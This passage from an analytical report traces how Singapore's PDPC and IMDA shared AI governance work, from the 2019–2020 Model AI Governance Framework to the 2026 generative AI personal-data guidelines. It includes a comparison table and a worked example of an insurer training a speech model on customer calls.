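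The documents better support the idea that the PDPC reused its accountability method. Both editions describe the Model Framework as "accountability-based", and one of its stated aims is to help organisations show that their practices align with the PDPA. The method also suited AI, for which few people could yet write detailed rules, because a regulator can require a company to justify its choices without first deciding which choice is right.

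Tan's two posts probably made the work easier. Yeong described the PDPC in 2017 as a "new and small department", whereas IMDA had money for research and programmes to promote AI. In a June 2018 fact sheet, IMDA listed the PDPC's paper among its own initiatives and said that these complemented its work to make Singapore a leading hub for AI. But Tan could also have issued the guidance in IMDA's name, so his holding both posts does not explain why the PDPC issued it. A more likely reason is that consumers would find reassurance about AI more credible from a body that fined companies than from one that promoted the technology. Tan's remark about the consequences of silence suggests this, although he did not say so outright.

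### The comparison with finance

The PDPC led on general AI guidance, but the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, was first to publish a set of principles. On 12 November 2018, two months before the first Model Framework, MAS issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for firms that use AI and data analytics in financial products and services.

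MAS and the PDPC worked together. MAS had helped with the PDPC's discussion paper, and its committee on the FEAT principles planned to use that paper in its discussions. According to *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025), MAS updated the principles in early 2019 to reflect the Model Framework. The PDPC warned companies that following its framework did not mean they had met their own sector's rules or guidelines.

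MAS, a sector regulator, produced AI guidance quickly, which weakens any claim that only the PDPC could have done so. But MAS was addressing firms it already supervised. The best argument for a regulator with a general remit is that a purely sectoral approach would have left businesses with no equivalent supervisor, such as online food shops, without guidance.

### The dispute over voluntary guidance

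The most detailed early criticism came in June 2019 from the Non-Profit Working Group on AI, a group of volunteers, researchers and data scientists. In its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019), the group welcomed the framework but doubted that companies would follow it under competitive pressure. Safeguards take time and money, so a company that expects its rivals to ignore the guidance and rush to market has a reason to do the same. The group suggested meetings at which companies could show each other that they were complying. It also wanted principles precise enough for the PDPC to monitor compliance, for example by collecting samples of companies' data and decisions.

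Its other complaint was about whom the PDPC had consulted. The acknowledgements in the first edition listed only companies and trade bodies, and the group asked the PDPC to seek out academics and civil society, perhaps through citizens' juries. The acknowledgements in the second edition list a somewhat wider range of people, including the group itself. That edition also includes a narrower version of an idea the group had adapted from MAS, that AI should meet at least the ethical standards that apply to people doing similar tasks. The PDPC's version covers only how much a company discloses about a decision.

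On enforcement, however, the revision softened the wording. In 2019 the PDPC wrote that organisations "should" develop a policy on explaining decisions and set up channels for feedback and review, but in 2020 it wrote that they "are encouraged to" do both. It also stated more firmly that algorithm audits were for cases where a regulator needed one for an investigation.

Allen and colleagues call the Singaporean approach "quasi-regulation", in which the government influences companies without formal rules. They think IMDA's double role as regulator and promoter has probably suited this collaborative style, and note that the government can legislate quickly if it needs to. But they question whether voluntary compliance will provide enough accountability as AI spreads, and suggest stronger measures might help.

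The government has answered such doubts in several ways. In 2018 the PDPC warned against writing rules too early, and the ministry still makes a similar point. When the MP Cai Yinzhou asked in February 2026 how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the Model Framework, MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing. The government also argues that binding law already covers many of the risks, and MDDI (2025) cited the PDPA, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act.

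That reply is strongest for the parts of the Model Framework that came from data protection, because a company that misuses personal data in an AI system can be penalised whether or not it has adopted the framework. It is weaker for the new parts, such as human review of automated decisions. In July 2026 the MP Alex Yeo was still asking whether the government would make human oversight mandatory for decisions that materially affect people, and what thresholds would trigger regulation (MDDI, 2026). According to a later MDDI answer, the ministry said it would consider how companies deploy the technology, what harms may arise and how well existing measures work. These factors are sensible, but a company could not use them to predict when guidance will become law. Sylvia Lim had asked a similar question in May about a later framework for AI agents, and MDDI (2026) named no trigger in its reply.

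There is little evidence of how many organisations used the Model Framework. The official announcement of January 2020, reproduced in CUJO AI's *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), said fifteen global companies had "taken up" the framework. MCI (2023) named DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft as adopters but gave no total. A reliable count would be hard to make because the framework is voluntary, companies may adopt only the parts they find relevant, and the companion guide leaves them to assess themselves.

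The published examples also describe companies' intentions more than their results. The 2019 edition describes how UCARE.AI, a healthcare technology company, estimated patients' bills for four private hospitals. It reports a fourfold improvement in accuracy over the hospitals' previous system. It states that automation would "effectively" remove discrimination by income and insurance coverage, but gives no test results to support this.

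## How AI work has been divided between the PDPC and IMDA since 2020

After the second edition of the Model Framework in January 2020, the PDPC's name gradually disappeared from Singapore's general guidance on AI. The commission kept the narrower job of explaining how the PDPA applies when AI systems use personal data.

### General guidance under IMDA's name

IMDA and the PDPC still worked together to develop AI Verify, a toolkit launched in May 2022 for companies that want to test their own AI systems. It combines software tests of a model with a checklist of the company's procedures. It sets no pass mark, but a company can use it to show customers how its system performs on matters such as fairness and explainability.

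In June 2023 IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary, to develop the toolkit as open-source software with help from companies. On 30 May 2024 the foundation and IMDA published a framework for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). Its subjects include incident reporting, independent testing and ways to identify AI-made content. In January 2026 IMDA alone issued a framework for AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with little human involvement, and it updated the framework in May and June. The framework advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can do and to decide who is responsible for its actions.

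No official document appears to explain why the name on the frameworks' covers changed. IMDA presented the later frameworks as building on the Model Framework but did not comment on the change. Its web page *Personal Data Protection*, updated in October 2025, still listed guiding private organisations on AI governance among the PDPC's roles. Since IMDA is legally the PDPC, it had no powers to transfer and no legal need to announce anything.

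The most likely reason for the change is that AI governance came to cover more than data protection. Labelling an AI-generated video has little to do with the PDPA, and IMDA was better placed than a regulator to run an open-source project with technology companies. The change probably did not involve new staff. Four months before AI Verify launched, Yeong Zee Kin was both the PDPC's deputy commissioner and head of IMDA's Data Innovation and Protection Group (DIPG), according to IMDA's *The driving force behind personal data protection* (2022). According to a profile from the Singapore Academy of Law (2025), he led the development of the Model Framework.

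### Using personal data without asking

Training an AI model can require the records of thousands of customers, many of whom will not reply to a request for consent. The 2020 amendments to the PDPA made such requests unnecessary in more cases. In *Opening Speech by Minister S Iswaran at 2nd Reading*, Iswaran (2020) explained the new rules to Parliament and mentioned AI among the technologies that depend on data.

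Under the business improvement exception, a company can use personal data without consent to run more efficiently, to learn about its customers, or to develop and improve products and services. The purpose must be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and the company must be unable to achieve it without the personal data. Related companies can share data for the same purposes if a contract or similar binding agreement requires them to protect it.

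The legitimate interests exception covers other uses, such as detecting fraud in a payment system, and requires more of the company, which must assess the risks to individuals and reduce them where it can. The company must then be satisfied that the overall benefit outweighs any remaining harm, and must disclose that it is relying on the exception.

Parliament also widened an exception for research to cover commercial work that is not immediately meant to produce a product, and created "deemed consent by notification". This lets a company use existing customers' data for a new purpose if it first concludes that the use is unlikely to affect them adversely, then tells them about it and gives them a reasonable time to opt out. Customers who stay silent count as having consented, but they can withdraw later. Iswaran's example was a bank that wants to use customers' voices to verify their identity.

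### The 2024 guidelines

None of these rules was written specifically for AI, so companies had to work out how they applied. In July 2023, the PDPC consulted on guidelines about AI systems that make recommendations, decisions or predictions, and it published the final text in March 2024. The PDPC's *Response to Feedback on Public Consultation on Proposed Advisory Guidelines* (2024) describes the guidelines' main purpose as helping organisations assess whether the consent exceptions apply. The PDPC's *Public Consultation for the Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2023) records that some respondents thought this reply had not dealt properly with their comments, and that the commission issued an addendum in April.

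The guidelines treat building a system separately from using it. A streaming service that trains a recommendation model on its subscribers' viewing histories might rely on the business improvement exception. When it later uses a subscriber's history to recommend films, it needs that subscriber's meaningful consent, or it can consider the legitimate interests exception.

Many companies buy such systems from suppliers, which are often data intermediaries with lighter duties under the PDPA. According to *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the PDPC wanted these suppliers to help their clients comply, for example by labelling data and recording where it came from. The firm thought this went beyond existing best practice. The PDPC also encouraged suppliers to help with consent and notification, although those duties fall only on the client.

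### Generative AI, from proposal to final text

On 2 June 2026 the PDPC proposed a second set of guidelines, on generative AI. The consultation closed on 1 July, and the final text came out on 20 July. CADE's *Singapore issues guidance on using personal data in generative AI systems* (2026) reports that 40 organisations and three individuals responded, and that the guidelines create no separate regime for generative AI.

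The most debated proposal concerned "User Data", meaning data that customers provide or generate by using a service. Companies had been relying on privacy notices with phrases such as "new product development". The PDPC considered such wording too vague to obtain consent for large-scale training or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and wanted an "AI-Specific Notification" that openly mentions AI development. According to Lee's Business Times report on the proposal, the commission's reasons were that companies might otherwise use data for services customers had never foreseen, such as financial profiling, and that a model might expose or reconstruct sensitive details.

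ASIFMA, a trade association for banks and asset managers, objected in its *Response to Public Consultation* (2026), arguing that AI is not inherently riskier than older ways of processing data. It wanted the notices limited to a model's initial training and thought a broad statement about "AI-related purposes" should be enough. Its members had found that customers who dislike AI rarely distinguish between its uses. It also warned that people who receive too many notices stop reading them.

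The table compares the draft with the final text, using law firms' accounts of both and ASIFMA's account of the draft.

| Issue | Draft, 2 June 2026 | Final text, 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague notice ("new product development") | Not enough for large-scale training or fine-tuning | Same |
| Details in an AI-specific notice | Four required as a minimum: what the model does, which data it needs, how training uses the data, how to refuse or withdraw | The same four, but only encouraged, as far as practicable |
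| Personal data behind a paywall or login | A company that wants to scrape it tells the website's owner, who assesses whether it is publicly available | A company that treats it as publicly available in an arguable case keeps a written explanation |
| Inaccurate data in a trained model | Adopt suitable techniques for removing it as they mature | Same, with filters on the model's output as an interim measure |

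The second row shows the clearest change. According to Drew Network Asia's *PDPC update* (2026), notices under the draft "must at the minimum include" the four details. In the final version, the PDPC encourages companies to include them, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Not all news reports reflected this change. Xinhua's *Singapore requires consent for reuse of user data in GenAI development* (2026) still described all four as requirements. Lee's *AI-specific notifications mandatory for firms using personal data to train AI models* (2026) reported that the notices were mandatory but that their content and a channel for opting out were not.

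Baker McKenzie also notes that a notice must still let people understand which data the company will use, how it will train the model and what the model does. For those three items, the PDPC gave up little more than control over the format. The change is bigger for the opt-out instructions, which a company no longer has to put in the notice. Customers keep their right under the PDPA to withdraw consent, but some will find it harder to learn how.

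ASIFMA got part of what it wanted when the PDPC confirmed that it requires no standard template and that one company can be both the developer and the user of a system. But the rule still covers fine-tuning, and ASIFMA's request to exempt data that companies had already collected seems to have failed. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026), earlier consent does not necessarily cover AI training. A company needs fresh consent if the training departs so far from the original purpose that a reasonable person would not consider it appropriate.

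The rules on scraping matter more to companies that build large models from web pages. These companies can collect personal data from open websites without consent, under an existing exception for publicly available data. Data behind a login or paywall can still count as public, and the PDPC's examples include a large forum that anyone can join and a news site with a few free articles. ASIFMA understood the draft to require the website's owner to judge whether the data was public, and asked what should happen if the owner never replied. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026) describes a different safeguard in the final text, which requires the company doing the scraping to record its reasoning and produce the record if the PDPC asks for it. Website owners who do not want scraping should put up barriers. This is quicker for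 developers, but it means the company that wants the data is the first to judge whether it is public.

### A worked example: training on customers' voices

An insurer might want to use its years of recorded customer calls to train a speech model that will read out answers in a natural voice.

The insurer should first consider whether it can anonymise the recordings, because the PDPA does not apply to anonymised data. It can remove names and policy numbers, but the model has to learn from the voices, and a voice can identify a person. Anonymising would be much easier if the insurer needed only transcripts.

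The insurer then checks the alternatives to asking for consent. A better telephone service is plausibly a business improvement, but the business improvement exception applies only if the insurer cannot achieve it without its customers' personal data. The exception would not apply if a licensed set of actors' recordings worked as well. The insurer could also rely on deemed consent by notification, provided it finds no likely adverse effect on customers and gives them time to opt out.

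If nothing else applies, the insurer needs consent, and telling customers that calls "may be recorded for quality and improvement" is not enough. The insurer could tell customers that it will use recordings of their voices to train an AI model, that the recordings help the model recognise speech patterns, and that the model will power a text-to-speech feature. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Data Festival*, gave a similar example of a customer service team, which she said could update its privacy policy and the scripts its staff use when asking for consent.

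The insurer cannot refuse to insure a customer who says no, unless training the model is reasonably necessary to provide the insurance, which is hard to imagine here. If a customer agrees and later asks for a correction, the insurer may be unable to remove one customer's voice from a trained model. The PDPC accepts that this is difficult, but expects the insurer to review the request individually and grant it where reasonable. It also encourages the insurer to remove inaccurate data from the training set before the next training run.

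The second step matters most because a company needs to send an AI-specific notice only when it relies on consent. An insurer that satisfies the business improvement exception can train on the recordings without sending one. Headlines that called the notices mandatory left out this limit. The number of customers who see a notice will depend on how strictly the PDPC interprets the condition that a company could not do without their data.

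### If a company ignores the guidance

IMDA and the PDPC both published guidance at the Singapore Data Festival on 20 July 2026. IMDA's chatbot guidelines recommend an information card that explains in plain language what a chatbot is for, how it may handle data and how to report problems. DBS, Google, Meta and others said they would use the guidelines.

IMDA cannot penalise a bank just for not publishing a card, because no rule requires one. The frameworks for generative AI and agents are also voluntary. A company that ignores them may lose customers who care about them, or face legal action under another law if its system causes harm.

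The PDPC's guidelines are not law either, but they interpret an Act that is. If the same bank trains a model on customers' recordings after giving only a vague notice, and no exception applies, the PDPC can find that it never had valid consent and use its ordinary enforcement powers, which include orders and fines. The bank could argue on appeal that the PDPC has misread the Act. But Rajah & Tann expects, in *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026), that the guidelines will play a key part in deciding whether an organisation has broken the law.

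Whether the PDPC or IMDA issued a document is therefore only a rough guide to its legal force. The PDPC also published a voluntary guide that day to federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Even under the generative AI guidelines, a company that skips a step the PDPC only encourages has not necessarily broken the law. Public agencies, which are exempt from the PDPA, can also use voluntary guidance. According to GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity*, the National Library Board and two other statutory boards plan to use IMDA's chatbot guidelines.

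### One official for both

DIPG handles both kinds of work. IMDA's *Data Innovation & Protection*, a web page from before April 2026, places the PDPC inside the group, with one division for policy and technology and another for consumer services and investigation. The group's management also includes a director for AI governance, and the Singapore Government Directory lists that director's unit directly under DIPG. The directory gives a PDPC email address for public enquiries to the whole group.

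The same IMDA page lists Ng Cher Pong as Commissioner and Denise Wong as his deputy. He therefore fills the gap between Lew Chuen Hong and Wong in the list of commissioners, which makes Wong the fifth, counting from Leong Keng Thai.

Wong runs both DIPG and the commission. According to the PDPC's announcement of her appointment, she is responsible for all of its regulatory and enforcement decisions and continues to oversee data and AI governance policy and "ecosystem development" at IMDA. Yeong, and later Wong, had led the group while serving as deputy under a Commissioner. Since April 2026, the head of the group has had the final say within the PDPC. Her work promoting the data and AI industries could therefore affect how strictly the PDPC interprets the business improvement exception in a case like the insurer's.

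The arrangement helps companies that deploy agents, which have to consider personal data and the agents' other risks together, because one official can keep the two sets of guidance consistent. When MLex interviewed Wong in July 2026 about privacy and Singapore's AI ambitions, she said, "I don't really see it as needing to balance". Teo made the supporting argument at the festival that customers share data only with organisations they trust. This argument is more convincing for a company that depends on customers' goodwill than for one that already has the recordings and would rather use an exception than ask people who might refuse.
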